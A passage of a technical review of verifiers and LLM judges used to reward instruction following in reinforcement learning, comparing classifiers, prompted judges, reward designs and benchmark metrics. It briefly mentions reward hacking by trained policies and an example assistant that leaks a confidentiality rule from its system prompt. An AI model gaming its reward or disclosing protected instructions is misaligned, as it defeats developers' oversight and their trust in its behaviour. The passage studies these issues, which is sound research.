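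Granularity may also explain the results for IF-Verifier-7B, which Peng and colleagues trained to give one verdict on all the soft constraints. With five constraints, it matched the classifier's agreement with human rankings, at 61.2, but the policy trained with it scored 7.5 points lower on FollowBench. Ren and colleagues didn't train a policy on separate IF-Verifier-7B verdicts, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the quality of its judgments and how much from the way the reward combined them.

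The classifier's clear advantage is its speed, which is more than 120 times that of QwQ-32B and about 25 times that of IF-Verifier-7B. Each training step in this work uses a batch of 96. Judging 96 groups with five constraints in a single queue would take QwQ-32B about an hour and the classifier about half a minute.

Computing rewards 120 times faster speeds up training by much less, because the policy still has to write its responses and update its weights. Peng and colleagues report that with QwQ-32B running on eight H800 GPUs, computing the rewards for a batch of 512 responses took about 180 seconds, and everything else in the training step took about 45. Even a verifier that took no time would make that step only five times faster. It would also free the eight GPUs. IF-Verifier-7B needed 120 seconds per batch but ran on one GPU, so it used a twelfth of QwQ-32B's GPU time.

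Using the classifier instead of the slower judge lowers scores on these benchmarks by between one and four points, but the reward takes much less computing power. That seems like a good trade for a group with limited computing power, in experiments that require many training runs. A developer about to release a model might reasonably prefer the slower judge.

### How much does partial credit help?

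The QwQ-32B comparison found a gain from separate verdicts, but it tested only one policy. Zhang and colleagues ran a broader test, training three small models on about 17,000 prompts, most with more than five constraints. Code checked the hard constraints, and DeepSeek-V3.1 served as a prompted judge for the soft ones. One set of runs used an instruction-level reward and another used a constraint-level reward, with everything else the same.

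The constraint-level reward produced the better score in 17 of 21 comparisons, usually by a small margin. On IFEval, it led by 1.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.1 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8 for Qwen3-4B. Its largest lead was 2.8 points, and its largest deficit was 1.3, on CFBench. Zhang and colleagues averaged five evaluation runs for each score, which makes small differences more credible but doesn't remove the variation between training runs.

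This effect is much smaller than the 5.3-point difference that Ren and colleagues found on FollowBench. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt instead of five, which makes it more likely that at least one satisfies every constraint and that the instruction-level reward provides a training signal. The training constraints may also have been easier for their policies. Partial credit should matter most when complete successes are rare, which may not have been the case often enough in these runs to show its benefit.

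### Turning failures into successes

Zhang and colleagues propose a different way to deal with rare successes, called hindsight instruction replay. It keeps the all-or-nothing reward but changes the instruction. Suppose the policy writes a cat poem with a bracketed title and no commas, but the poem is cheerful. It earns 0 under the original instruction. The method then deletes "keep the tone melancholy" from the instruction and adds the same poem to the training data as a response to the shorter version, with a reward of 1.

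The policy trains on both copies and learns that this poem is a good answer to one instruction and a bad answer to another that differs only in the request about tone. An averaged reward of 0.67 would not show which constraint made the difference. The idea comes from robotics and game-playing research, where an agent that misses its goal can still learn by treating the place it reached as the goal.

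For each prompt, the policy writes six responses, and the method picks two failures to replay. It scores each failure by

diversity + λ × share of constraints met,

where diversity is the entropy of the response, a measure of how uncertain the policy was about each word as it wrote. The weight λ starts at 2 and grows by 5% with every training step. Early on, the method favors unusual attempts, and later it favors those that came close to satisfying everything.

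The method beat both standard rewards on all seven benchmarks. On IFEval, it scored 83.6 compared with 79.1 for the constraint-level reward on Llama-3.2-3B, 81.0 compared with 77.3 on Qwen2.5-7B, and 86.3 compared with 85.8 on Qwen3-4B. On IFBench, whose constraints are less familiar to models, it beat the constraint-level reward by about four points for each model. DeepSeek-V3.1 also served as the judge in evaluation, so the policies may have benefited from learning that model's preferences on benchmarks with soft constraints. That can't explain the gains on IFEval and IFBench, which use code to check responses.

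Choosing which failures to replay accounts for some of the improvement. With failures picked at random, Llama-3.2-3B scored 79.9 on IFEval, barely above the 79.1 it reached with constraint-level rewards and no replay. Qwen2.5-7B gained more from random replay, rising from 77.3 to 79.5. Qwen3-4B did slightly worse with random replay than with no replay.

Hindsight replay, like the gradual build-up of constraints that Ren and colleagues use, supplies easier versions of an instruction. The build-up fixes the shorter versions before training, while replay tailors them to what the policy managed to do. Replay therefore needs a separate, accurate verdict on every constraint. If the judge wrongly passes the cheerful poem on "keep the tone melancholy", that constraint stays in the instruction and the poem earns the full reward. A false fail is less harmful because the shortened instruction only omits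 a constraint that the poem met.

### What large laboratories have published

Laboratories that train much larger models also combine several kinds of feedback. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on models from Alibaba, describes three. Rules score instruction following and format; according to the report, well-designed rules are highly precise and prevent reward hacking. For tasks with a reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compares the response with that answer. For the rest, a reward model trained on human preferences gives an overall score. None of the three is a learned verifier for individual constraints.

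*GLM-4.5* (2025), on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, comes closer. It describes a separate reinforcement learning stage for instruction following, which uses GRPO and training data covering 151 types of constraint. The feedback comes from deterministic rules, a trained reward model and a critique model. When the model was trained on instruction following alone, its score on SysBench, a test of following system prompts, rose along with the reward, and the developers saw no clear evidence of reward hacking over roughly 1,000 steps.

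They credit the combination of three feedback signals for this, but they don't report what happens when they remove one. They also don't explain how they weight the signals or whether the trained reward model judges constraints one at a time. The recipe is consistent with the smaller experiments, in which code plus a model's judgment usually beat either alone, but it adds little evidence about learned verifiers specifically.

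Its successor, *GLM-5* (2026), kept the general approach. It combines rules with trained outcome reward models and generative reward models, and treats instruction-following failures as basic errors to remove, along with factual and logical mistakes. The developers also added responses written by human experts as examples of style, because they had noticed that training only on model-written text tends to produce verbose, formulaic writing. A response can have these faults and still satisfy every constraint in the prompt.

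## What does a verifier's accuracy figure tell you?

Ren and colleagues report that their classifier, trained on pseudo-labels, gave the right verdict on 85.3% of test examples. When they trained the same model on labels written by people, it scored 86.1%. They conclude from the small gap that noise in the pseudo-labels does little harm.

The test set was a tenth of the classifier's data, or about 1,400 examples, so a gap of 0.8 points is about 11 examples. Each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the result is consistent with human labels making no difference or improving accuracy by about three points.

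The source of the test labels matters more, and Ren and colleagues don't specify it. If people labeled the test examples, 85.3% measures how often the classifier agrees with a person, and the comparison is good evidence that pseudo-labels work nearly as well for training. If the test used pseudo-labels, 85.3% measures how well the classifier guesses whether the instruction contained the constraint. A perfect verifier might then score lower. With the invented error rates used earlier, where 30% of the negatives and 10% of the positives are wrong, it would agree with only 80% of the pseudo-labels.

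The test examples also come from the same source as the training examples. Each constraint appears in two examples, one positive and one negative. If Ren and colleagues split the data at random, then for about 90% of the test examples, the training set included the other response to the same constraint. If the test used pseudo-labels, it contained no correctly labeled failed attempts, and accuracy on failed attempts could be much lower. Ren and colleagues also don't specify which of their three classifiers had the 85.3% accuracy.

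### The same verifier on different data

Even if the 85.3% holds up on new responses, its meaning depends on how many of them violate their constraints. Suppose a verifier is right 85.3% of the time on satisfied constraints and 85.3% of the time on violated ones. The table shows what happens when it judges 1,000 response–constraint pairs. Its last column gives the F1 score for violations, which is

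F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false fails).

| Share of pairs that are violations | Violations caught | False fails | "Violated" verdicts that are correct | F1 on violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 427 of 500 | 74 of 500 | 85% | 0.85 |
| 25% | 213 of 250 | 110 of 750 | 66% | 0.74 |
| 10% | 85 of 100 | 132 of 900 | 39% | 0.54 |

In the last row, the verifier still catches 85 of the 100 violations. But there are nine times as many satisfied constraints as violations, and it wrongly marks more than 85 of them as violated. Most of its "violated" verdicts are therefore wrong, although 98% of its "satisfied" verdicts are right.

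This matters for training because violations become rarer as the policy improves. After training, Ren and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B policy satisfied 77% to 85% of the constraints on three benchmarks. At those rates, only 50% to 63% of this verifier's "violated" verdicts would be correct, so the reward would become less reliable during training even if the verifier stayed the same.

The example also assumes that the verifier judges satisfied and violated constraints equally well, which a single accuracy figure can't show. On a test with equal numbers of each, a verifier that is right on 95.6% of satisfied constraints and 75% of violated ones scores 85.3%, and so does one with those two numbers swapped. If only a tenth of the constraints are violated, the first verifier's accuracy rises to 93.5% and the second's falls to 77.1%.

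One remedy is balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on satisfied constraints and the accuracy on violated ones, however many there are of each. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) uses it for this reason. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, make the general case for it. They start from a related quantity, Youden's J:

J = accuracy on satisfied constraints + accuracy on violated constraints − 1.

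A verifier that guesses has a J of 0, and a perfect one has a J of 1. If a verifier's error rates are the same for two policies, the measured difference in how often they satisfy constraints will be J times the true difference. The verifier in the table has a J of 0.706, so a true difference of 10 percentage points would appear as 7.1 points.

Collot and colleagues give an example in which the choice of metric changes which judge looks better. Of 1,000 examples, 83 were violations. Judge A caught 63 of them and raised 133 false alarms, while judge B caught 47 and raised 69. Judge B had higher accuracy (90% to 85%) and a higher F1, but judge A had higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). In 75.2% of 100,000 simulated comparisons, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked models best, compared with 67.5% for ordinary accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

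Ranking models is a different task from rewarding responses, though. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so each violation a judge flags counts for more when the judge flags fewer of them. For a single constraint and a large group of responses, the gap in average advantage between responses that satisfy the constraint and those that violate it is J divided by the standard deviation of the verdicts, which is 1.55 for judge A and 1.53 for judge B. By this rough calculation, the two judges would be about equally good as rewards, although every standard metric rates one above the other.

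### Judges that lose to a constant answer

*MCJudgeBench*, published in May 2026, shows how misleading plain accuracy can be. It contains 141 instructions with 653 constraints. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote the responses, because a stronger one would have made too few mistakes. People labeled each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no". One instruction asks for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e", and the response is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." The response gets a "yes" for the number of sentences and for grammar, but a "no" for avoiding the letter.

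Of the 653 labels, 555 are "yes", 33 are "partial" and 65 are "no". A judge that always answered "yes" would therefore have an accuracy of 0.850. The benchmark's developers tested seven models, four of them both with and without reasoning, and eight of the resulting 11 settings scored below 0.850.

Those eight judges are still more useful than a constant answer, which would give every response the same reward and teach the policy nothing. Macro-F1 reflects this better. It computes F1 separately for each label and averages the results, so rare labels count as much as common ones. Always answering "yes" earns an F1 of 0.92 on "yes" and 0 on the other two labels, for a macro-F1 of 0.31. All 11 settings beat that. The table shows six of them, with the share of constraints on which the judge changed its answer at least once in five runs:

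| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.850 | 0.31 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 0.858 | 0.598 | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 0.828 | 0.637 | 5.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 0.848 | 0.603 | 14.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 0.822 | 0.585 | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.853 | 0.529 | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.770 | 0.441 | 35.4% |

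Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best macro-F1. Qwen3.5-4B came within half a point of Gemini on accuracy but was clearly worse on macro-F1. It also belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the responses, which may have helped it.

Changing a few verdicts on the 33 "partial" cases would noticeably change macro-F1, because those cases determine a third of the score. Most judges labelled the majority of them "yes", and those verdicts are false passes if the reward should treat partial compliance as a violation.

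Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, provide something more useful than any single score, which is the full counts of right and wrong verdicts. People labeled 305 pairs of a constraint and a piece of text, and found 227 constraints satisfied and 78 violated. Each constraint applied to one part of a longer document. The judges saw either the whole document or only the relevant passage. The percentages below follow from the published counts:

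| Judge and text shown | Violations caught | Satisfied constraints approved | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, whole document | 4 of 78 | 205 of 227 | 68.5% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, passage only | 49 of 78 | 131 of 227 | 59.0% | 60.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, whole document | 10 of 78 | 224 of 227 | 76.7% | 55.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B, passage only | 33 of 78 | 221 of 227 | 83.3% | 69.8% |

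Qwen2.5-32B approved almost everything and caught 4 violations when given the whole document. When given only the passage, it caught 49, but its accuracy fell by more than nine points because it also rejected many good passages. Choosing by accuracy would therefore favor the whole-document setup, even though it finds almost no violations.

The last row shows the setup that Goldstein and colleagues use to score models and to reward a policy. It has the best accuracy and balanced accuracy, but it still passes 45 of the 78 violations. They chose the 305 pairs partly according to Qwen2.5-32B's own verdicts, so the mix of satisfied and violated constraints differs from the natural one, and Qwen's results in particular may not carry over to ordinary use.

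### Consistent verdicts and correct ones

The five repeated runs in *MCJudgeBench* used identical inputs, so the changes between them come from random sampling. Reasoning improved macro-F1 for all four models tested with and without it, but made three of them less consistent. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer on 2.9% of constraints without reasoning and 14.1% with it.

Reordering the constraints or reformatting the prompt also changed 2.9% to 10.5% of the judges' answers, depending on the model. When these changes affected correctness, they usually turned wrong answers into right ones about as often as the reverse. So an inconsistent judge isn't necessarily inaccurate. Consistency doesn't show that a judge is accurate either, since one that always says "yes" is perfectly consistent.

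A judge's stability may also depend on what it judges. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini assessed more than 3,400 pairs of responses and criteria written by experts. Its verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs, which is probably the average agreement between two runs. On the same measure, the judges in *MCJudgeBench* ranged from 98.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning to 81.9% for Llama 3.2 3B.

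A binary classifier avoids this problem because it samples no text. The advantage is limited, though, because random errors tend to cancel out over many responses, while a classifier that misjudges a melancholy poem will make the same mistake every time.

### From one verdict to a whole response

Accuracy figures describe single verdicts, but the policy learns from a reward that combines all the verdicts on a response. Suppose the reward requires every constraint to pass, and the verifier is right 85.3% of the time on each constraint, with independent errors. A response that satisfies all five of its constraints then earns the reward only 45% of the time. With ten constraints, this falls to 20%.

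Averaging the verdicts is gentler on that response, but it has a cost of its own. Suppose that one response satisfies all five constraints and another satisfies four, and that each verdict is 0 or 1. With the same verifier, the rewards compare as follows:

| Reward | Better response scores higher | Tie | Worse response scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the verdicts | 59% | 28% | 13% |
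| All or nothing | 42% | 54% | 4% |

The average distinguishes the two responses more often than the all-or-nothing reward does, but it also puts them in the wrong order three times as often. The all-or-nothing reward usually gives a tie, and when it doesn't, it orders them correctly about 91% of the time. That advantage disappears for weaker responses, because if one satisfies four constraints and the other three, the all-or-nothing reward gives a tie 91% of the time.

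This may help explain a result that conflicts with the experiments favoring partial credit. When He and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick with their verifier, it scored 58.1 on their benchmark with an all-or-nothing reward and 53.6 when the reward was the share of criteria met. They suggest that the fractional reward is noisier because the verifier sometimes misjudges individual criteria. The calculation fits that explanation for a strong policy, which often satisfies all or nearly all the criteria, but a weak policy would get too many ties from the all-or-nothing reward. He and colleagues also point out that their benchmark counts only complete successes, which matches the all-or-nothing reward.

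### Testing judges on ordinary mistakes

The most demanding public test of constraint judgments is probably *IF-RewardBench*, from March 2026. Its 842 instructions include multi-turn conversations and conversations with system prompts, and 16 models wrote its 6,011 responses. People judged most of the responses, and code checked the constraints that came with a script. The violations are mistakes that models made while trying to comply.

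The benchmark also tests whether a judge can rank responses, which is closer to what GRPO needs. All the responses to an instruction come from the same model, so they differ less in style and general quality. One response ranks above another only if it satisfies every constraint the other does, plus at least one more. If one cat poem has the right tone but contains a comma, and another has no commas but the wrong tone, the benchmark doesn't rank them. Annotators then reviewed each ranked pair and discarded the ambiguous ones, keeping 71.2%.

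The table gives each judge's F1 on satisfied and violated constraints. The last column gives Kendall's tau between the ranking implied by the judge's verdicts and the human ranking, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

| Judge | F1, satisfied | F1, violated | Ranking correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
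| QwQ-32B | 0.865 | 0.455 | 0.356 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.848 | 0.282 | 0.230 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.751 | 0.297 | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.801 | 0.151 | 0.094 |

The first column hardly separates good judges from bad ones. Since 74.6% of the constraints are satisfied, a judge that approved everything would score about 0.85 on it, better than the last three models in the table. The differences appear in the second column, where Gemini-3-Pro scores more than four times as high as Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. (The proprietary models here are about a year old, so current ones probably come closer to people.)

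Given this benchmark's mix of satisfied and violated constraints, a verifier that was right 85.3% of the time on each kind would have an F1 of about 0.75 on violations and 0.90 on satisfied constraints. It would match people at finding violations and clearly beat Gemini-3-Pro. A 7-billion-parameter classifier trained on 14,000 noisy examples is unlikely to do that. The test set behind its 85.3% was probably much easier, and its accuracy would probably fall on mistakes like those in this benchmark.

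Ranking scores also depend on the test. Ren and colleagues measured a tau of about 0.61 to 0.63 for their classifier, but this isn't directly comparable to Gemini-3-Pro's 0.609 on *IF-RewardBench* because their test was easier. Each group in it included responses that satisfied anywhere from one constraint to all of them, so many of the pairs were easy to order. QwQ-32B outscored the classifier on that test, with a tau of 0.75 to 0.78, but scored 0.356 on *IF-RewardBench*, in a slightly different setup.

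The 22 judges tested on *IF-RewardBench* don't include IF-Verifier-7B, IF-Critic or this classifier, and none of the three seems to have a published score on it. The benchmark covers eight dedicated reward models, but only for ranking whole responses, without a list of constraints. The best of them, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, reached a correlation of 0.133, compared with 0.513 for Gemini-3-Flash on the same task. Those low scores are weak evidence of how a constraint classifier would do, because it has the easier task of judging one named constraint at a time. The low score of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that the 7B classifier started from, is not conclusive either, since fine-tuning can change a model's judgments a great deal.

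### Is human agreement a ceiling?

The human judges scored only 0.744 on violations because they disagreed with the people who wrote the labels about many cases. That score can look like a ceiling for verifiers, because when two careful people disagree about whether a poem is melancholy, a verifier can't agree with both.

A verifier's accuracy can exceed human agreement, however. After cross-checking, the final labels in *IF-RewardBench* should be more reliable than one person's first judgment, so a good verifier could agree with them more often than a new annotator does. A verifier can also exceed human agreement for bad reasons. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested judges on human ratings of answers to everyday questions. Individual raters matched the average of the others 55.4% of the time, while the judges matched the human ratings 65% to 72%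 of the time. But a baseline given only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer scored 68.1%, and no judge was significantly better than that.

Their study is also the closest thing to an outside test of classifiers as judges. It covers two "decision models", which take any written criterion and return probabilities over the possible answers without writing text. The criteria came from seven benchmarks on subjects such as essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies, not from instructions with constraints. On yes-or-no criteria, one of the models, Jev, was right on 81.0% for chemistry answers and 77.1% for health advice. Three inexpensive language models scored 76.1% to 79.2% on chemistry and 70.4% to 79.6% on health, and cost 29 to 325 times as much as Jev to run over the whole study. So a classifier can match prompted judges on criteria it wasn't specifically trained for,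 though both decision models are commercial products and probably had far more training than a research classifier.

Rao and Callison-Burch also found that the two kinds of judge make the same mistakes. In cases where Jev was most confident and disagreed with the human label, the language models gave the same answer as Jev 96.0% of the time, whereas independent errors would have produced about 50% agreement. Some of these disagreements may come from errors in the human labels, but high agreement between a trained verifier and a large model is still weak evidence that the verifier is right. On a test set labeled by a large model, the mistakes they share will count as correct answers.

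### Which tests predict a useful verifier?

A benchmark score matters only if it predicts how well a verifier works in practice. *IF-RewardBench* tested this with 300 new instructions from a chat platform. For each instruction, a model wrote eight responses, people labeled every constraint, and 15 judges each picked one response as the best. The paper measured each judge's success as the share of constraints that its chosen responses satisfied.

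The developers then compared this with the judges' scores on four benchmarks, including the IFBench from *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025), an earlier paper by Peng and colleagues. This IFBench tests reward models and has 444 instructions, each with one response that satisfies every constraint and one that violates some. Pyatkin and colleagues made a different benchmark, also called IFBench, that tests policies, and 90 of the instructions in *IF-RewardBench* come from that one.

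Fifteen judges make 105 pairs. Based on the published scores for ranking whole responses, this is how often each benchmark put the more successful judge of a pair first:

| Benchmark | Pairs of judges in the right order |
|---|---|
| *IF-RewardBench* | 96 of 105 |
| LLMBar (adversarial part) | 85 of 105 |
| RewardBench 2 (constraint section) | 84 of 105 |
| IFBench (for reward models) | 83 of 105 |

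*IF-RewardBench* predicted success best, which supports testing judges on realistic mistakes and on several responses at once. The comparison somewhat favors it because the same team built the benchmark and the new test and labeled both with the same procedure. With only 15 judges, the ranking of the other three benchmarks means little.

The differences in success were also small. When the judges assessed each constraint separately, the responses chosen by Gemini-3-Flash satisfied 85.1% of constraints and those chosen by Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct satisfied 80.7%, although the two judges' ranking correlations on the benchmark were 0.572 and 0.094. Eight responses from the same model often satisfy about the same number of constraints, which limits how much a better judge can gain by choosing among them. Reinforcement learning doesn't have that limit, because the policy can move toward responses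 it rarely wrote before. A poor verifier could therefore do more harm as a reward model than this test suggests.

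## Which constraints do verifiers misjudge, and why?

A verifier can misjudge a constraint because it lacks the ability to check it, because its input leaves out necessary information, or because people disagree about whether the response satisfies the constraint. Each cause needs a different remedy.

| Cause of the error | Example constraint | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing skill | "Use at most 12 words in each point" | Code, or a stronger model |
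| Missing information | "Keep following the rule I gave you earlier" | Adding the earlier message |
| No agreed answer | "Make it slightly whimsical" | Rewriting the constraint |

Most of the evidence on which constraints are hard comes from prompted judges, not trained verifiers.

### Counting and keywords

The clearest failures of skill involve counting. In the two-response test from Peng and colleagues, QwQ-32B picked the better response in only 31.5% of pairs that differed on hard constraints, compared with 60.6% for code.

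Ties probably count as failures in this test, so the other 68.5% of pairs may include many where QwQ-32B gave both responses the same verdict rather than preferring the worse one. For example, it might pass both a 190-word answer and a 210-word answer when the limit is 200 words. When the verdicts are used as rewards, a tie like this gives the policy no signal about length, which is less harmful than rewarding the wrong response.

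Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length, scored 19.7% on the hard constraints and 45.3% on the soft ones. QwQ-32B scored 11.8 points higher on the hard constraints but only 2.8 points higher on the soft ones. This pattern makes sense if written reasoning mainly helps a judge keep count, though the two models also differ in other ways.

*IF-RewardBench* seems to contradict these results. It found that judges were generally better at numerical and format constraints than at other kinds, and attributes this to the clear standards for checking them. But the two tests contain different constraints. *IF-RewardBench* counts a request for "two different solutions" as a numerical constraint, and almost any model can count to two. The difficulty probably comes from large counts and near misses, so a judge may do well on numerical constraints overall and still be unreliable when a response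 is close to a word limit.

Code is the best remedy when the constraint applies to the whole response. It works less well for "generate 10 titles, each no more than 8 words", because a script must first find the titles. "Bold all adjectives that express feelings" is even harder, because the script would need to identify those adjectives. For length limits like the one on titles, developers could reuse the method Wen and colleagues applied to their training labels, in which a model finds the passages and a script counts the words. During reinforcement learning, this would require an extra model call.

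Code checks also have bugs. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark with 36 code-checked constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed samples of responses that had narrowly failed, and people confirmed the problems it found. When a model quoted the instructions before answering, the checker sometimes extracted the quoted answer tag instead of the real one, which affected more than 7,500 scored rows. The sentence splitter also mishandled JSON and tables. A policy trained with such a checker would lose reward for formatting choices unrelated to the constraint.

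### Constraints that depend on one another

Some constraints apply only under a condition. One example in *IF-RewardBench* asks for a description of a painting, in English if the painting contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. The painting is the *Mona Lisa*, so the description should be in Chinese. A verifier has to settle whether there is an animal in the painting before it can check the language. If it is right 90% of the time on each step, with independent errors, its final verdict is right only about 82% of the time. (This includes the cases where two mistakes cancel out.)

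*IF-RewardBench* found that judges did worse on such conditions, and on chains of tasks with separate requirements, than on single constraints or plain lists of them. One example of a chain is to give the year of a painting, then its background, then its impact. The judge has to find where each part begins and ends, as well as check what it contains.

Dependence between constraints also creates problems for the reward. In one *MCJudgeBench* example, the instruction is to give the age rating of a violent video game, followed by an unemotional explanation of at most 50 characters. The response is only "R-rated". Human annotators marked both constraints on the rating as satisfied, but marked the constraints on including an explanation, keeping it under the limit, and keeping it unemotional as violated. A reward that averages these five verdicts would be 0.4, because the response loses credit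 three times for one omission.

A program that counts characters would find zero in the missing explanation and pass it. Treating the length and tone constraints as inapplicable would raise the reward to 0.67. None of these choices is obviously correct, but the verifier and the people who label its training data need to use the same one.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in systems that judge AI agents operating a computer. When criteria are not logically independent, one early error carries over into later criteria and multiplies the penalty. Separately, the developers mark some criteria as conditional when they write the checklist, then update them after the agent has attempted the task. They attribute roughly half of their verifier's improvement in agreement to better-designed criteria alone. That estimate is anecdotal, but it suggests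 that some apparent verification failures come from poorly written checklists.

### Earlier turns and system prompts

In a conversation, the constraints on a response may come from a message several turns earlier, or from a system prompt, which the developer writes and the user normally doesn't see. The verifier then has to work out which constraints still apply. *IF-RewardBench* shows how much difficulty this adds. Judges ranked responses either by giving a verdict on each item of a prepared checklist or by comparing whole responses without one. The table gives the correlation with the human ranking, with the checklist result first.

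| Judge | Single turn | Several turns | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.561 / 0.589 | 0.599 / 0.460 | 0.555 / 0.489 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.359 / 0.397 | 0.412 / 0.257 | 0.415 / 0.208 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.429 / 0.359 | 0.428 / 0.263 | 0.409 / 0.189 |

These judges did about as well on conversations and system prompts as on single requests when they had a checklist, but their scores dropped sharply without one. Judging whether a response meets a constraint therefore seems no harder in a long conversation, as long as the judge is given the constraints.

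The worst results came from conflicts between the system prompt and the user. In one example, the system prompt requires exactly one sentence in double quotation marks. The user asks why Algiers is the best place for a vacation and asks for at least two sentences in single quotation marks. The benchmark gives the system prompt priority, so the one-sentence answer is correct. Gemini-3-Flash chose it, but GPT-5-mini and GLM-4.6 preferred the answer that followed the user's instructions. GLM-4.6's explanation was that a user's latest and most specific instructions usually take priority.

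On the part of the benchmark with frequent conflicts like this, 14 of the 16 judges had a negative correlation with the human ranking. GLM-4.6 had the lowest, at −0.568, so it ranked the wrong response higher nearly four times out of five if ties were rare. These judges could see both prompts but applied the wrong priority rule. The remedy is to resolve the conflict before judging, so that the checklist contains "wrap the response in double quotation marks" and omits the overruled request.

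The checklist must also be correct, because even a perfect verifier will penalize a good response if the list still contains a constraint that no longer applies. The *IF-RewardBench* annotators had to look for constraints that a model had missed, invented or paraphrased wrongly, and for ones from earlier turns that had expired. Canaverde and colleagues track the active constraints at every turn and have the judge assess each one separately.

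The information a verifier needs can also be present but hard to use. In *MCJudgeBench*, faithfulness constraints require a response to stick to material supplied by the user. When the response was reworded or the judge's prompt was rearranged, several of the commercial judges changed their verdicts more often on these constraints than on most other categories.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* found a similar pattern in newer judges. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, contains research reports that average about 7,000 tokens and records of coding agents' work that average about 49,000. On the reports, 17 of the 18 judges were well above chance. Their balanced accuracy averaged 93.8% on format, 90.4% on dates and numbers, 88.8% on facts and 87.8% on logic. Most judges did worse on the coding records, where evidence for one criterion may be spread over many actions.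 GPT-5.4 had the best score there, 89.4%, compared with the human reference of 90.5%.

### Style and situation

*IF-RewardBench* found the widest gap between judges and people on constraints of style and situation. A style constraint might ask for magical realism. A situation constraint might ask the model to answer as Churchill near the end of the Second World War, or as an elderly person with Alzheimer's disease whose memories are confused and fragmented. The paper suggests that a yes-or-no verdict may not suit such constraints, because a response can satisfy them partially.

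At least some of the judges' errors reflect a lack of skill, though constraints with no correct answer may explain others. People answered the same yes-or-no questions and agreed with the final labels much more often than the judges did. If a lack of correct answers were the whole explanation, people would have done badly too, and the gap would have been small.

A scale finer than yes or no is easy to set up. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to score, from 0 to 10, how well a passage meets a qualitative constraint. But RuVerBench uses yes-or-no labels because a graded scale needs extra design and much more subjective calibration. Two judges may agree that a speech sounds like Churchill and still give it a 6 and an 8. The difference wouldn't matter if one judge scored every response and used the scale consistently, since GRPO only compares responses to the same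 prompt. It would matter if the reward averaged this score with others, or if a developer set a passing grade.

Another option is to split the constraint into more specific ones, such as speaking in the first person, treating the war as still under way and using formal rhetoric. These are easier to check, but a speech could satisfy all three without sounding like Churchill. Splitting works better for constraints that are lists of requirements than for those that describe an overall impression.

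### Partial satisfaction

The judges tested in *MCJudgeBench* were best at identifying "yes", worse at "no" and worst by far at "partial", which most of them tended to label "yes". For example, if an instruction asks for a melancholy cat poem and the response is melancholy for three lines but ends on a joke, the correct label for the tone constraint would probably be "partial".

RuVerBench reports the same tendency in a review of frontier models' mistakes. One common error was to accept partial evidence as full compliance. In one example, a system prompt tells an assistant never to reveal secret keys or mention this rule to the user. The assistant refuses to reveal a key but explains that the workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. The judge approves the response because the assistant protected the key, and overlooks that it disclosed the rule.

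The other common error was adding requirements that the criterion did not contain, such as particular wording or an unrequested explanation. This error produces false fails, while the first produces false passes, so a stricter prompt can reduce false passes but increase false fails. Telling judges to require explicit and complete satisfaction raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding records by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. On research reports, it lowered the scores of four of the six judges tested.

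Changing the judge can have the same effect. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) replaced Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-6.1-Sol inside the same verifier. On one set of agent tasks, the swap led to about 92 fewer false passes and 155 more false fails per run through the data, but F1 did not clearly change. A developer who looked only at F1 would miss that the verifier is much stricter with GPT-6.1-Sol.

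If a third label, "partial," earned a reward of 0.5, the policy would gain something by moving from a cheerful poem to a mostly sad one, and more by fixing the last line. With only two labels, the developer can reward only the first step, by counting partial compliance as satisfaction, or only the second, by counting it as a violation.

Judges can't yet apply the third label reliably, and the label adds another boundary to disagree about. *Autorubric* (2026) gives an extreme case from the grading of chemistry answers. On a criterion that covered partial explanations, Gemini 3 Flash's agreement with the human grader was −0.385 on a scale where 0 is chance. The judge tended to award credit that the grader withheld. Agreement was 0.831 on a question that asked students to find errors in someone else's answer, where each error is either found or missed.

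For now, splitting the constraint seems more promising than adding a label. "Support all three points with evidence" can become three constraints, one for each point, and averaging the three judgments gives partial credit. This won't help with the poem, because its tone is harder to divide.

### Constraints without an agreed answer

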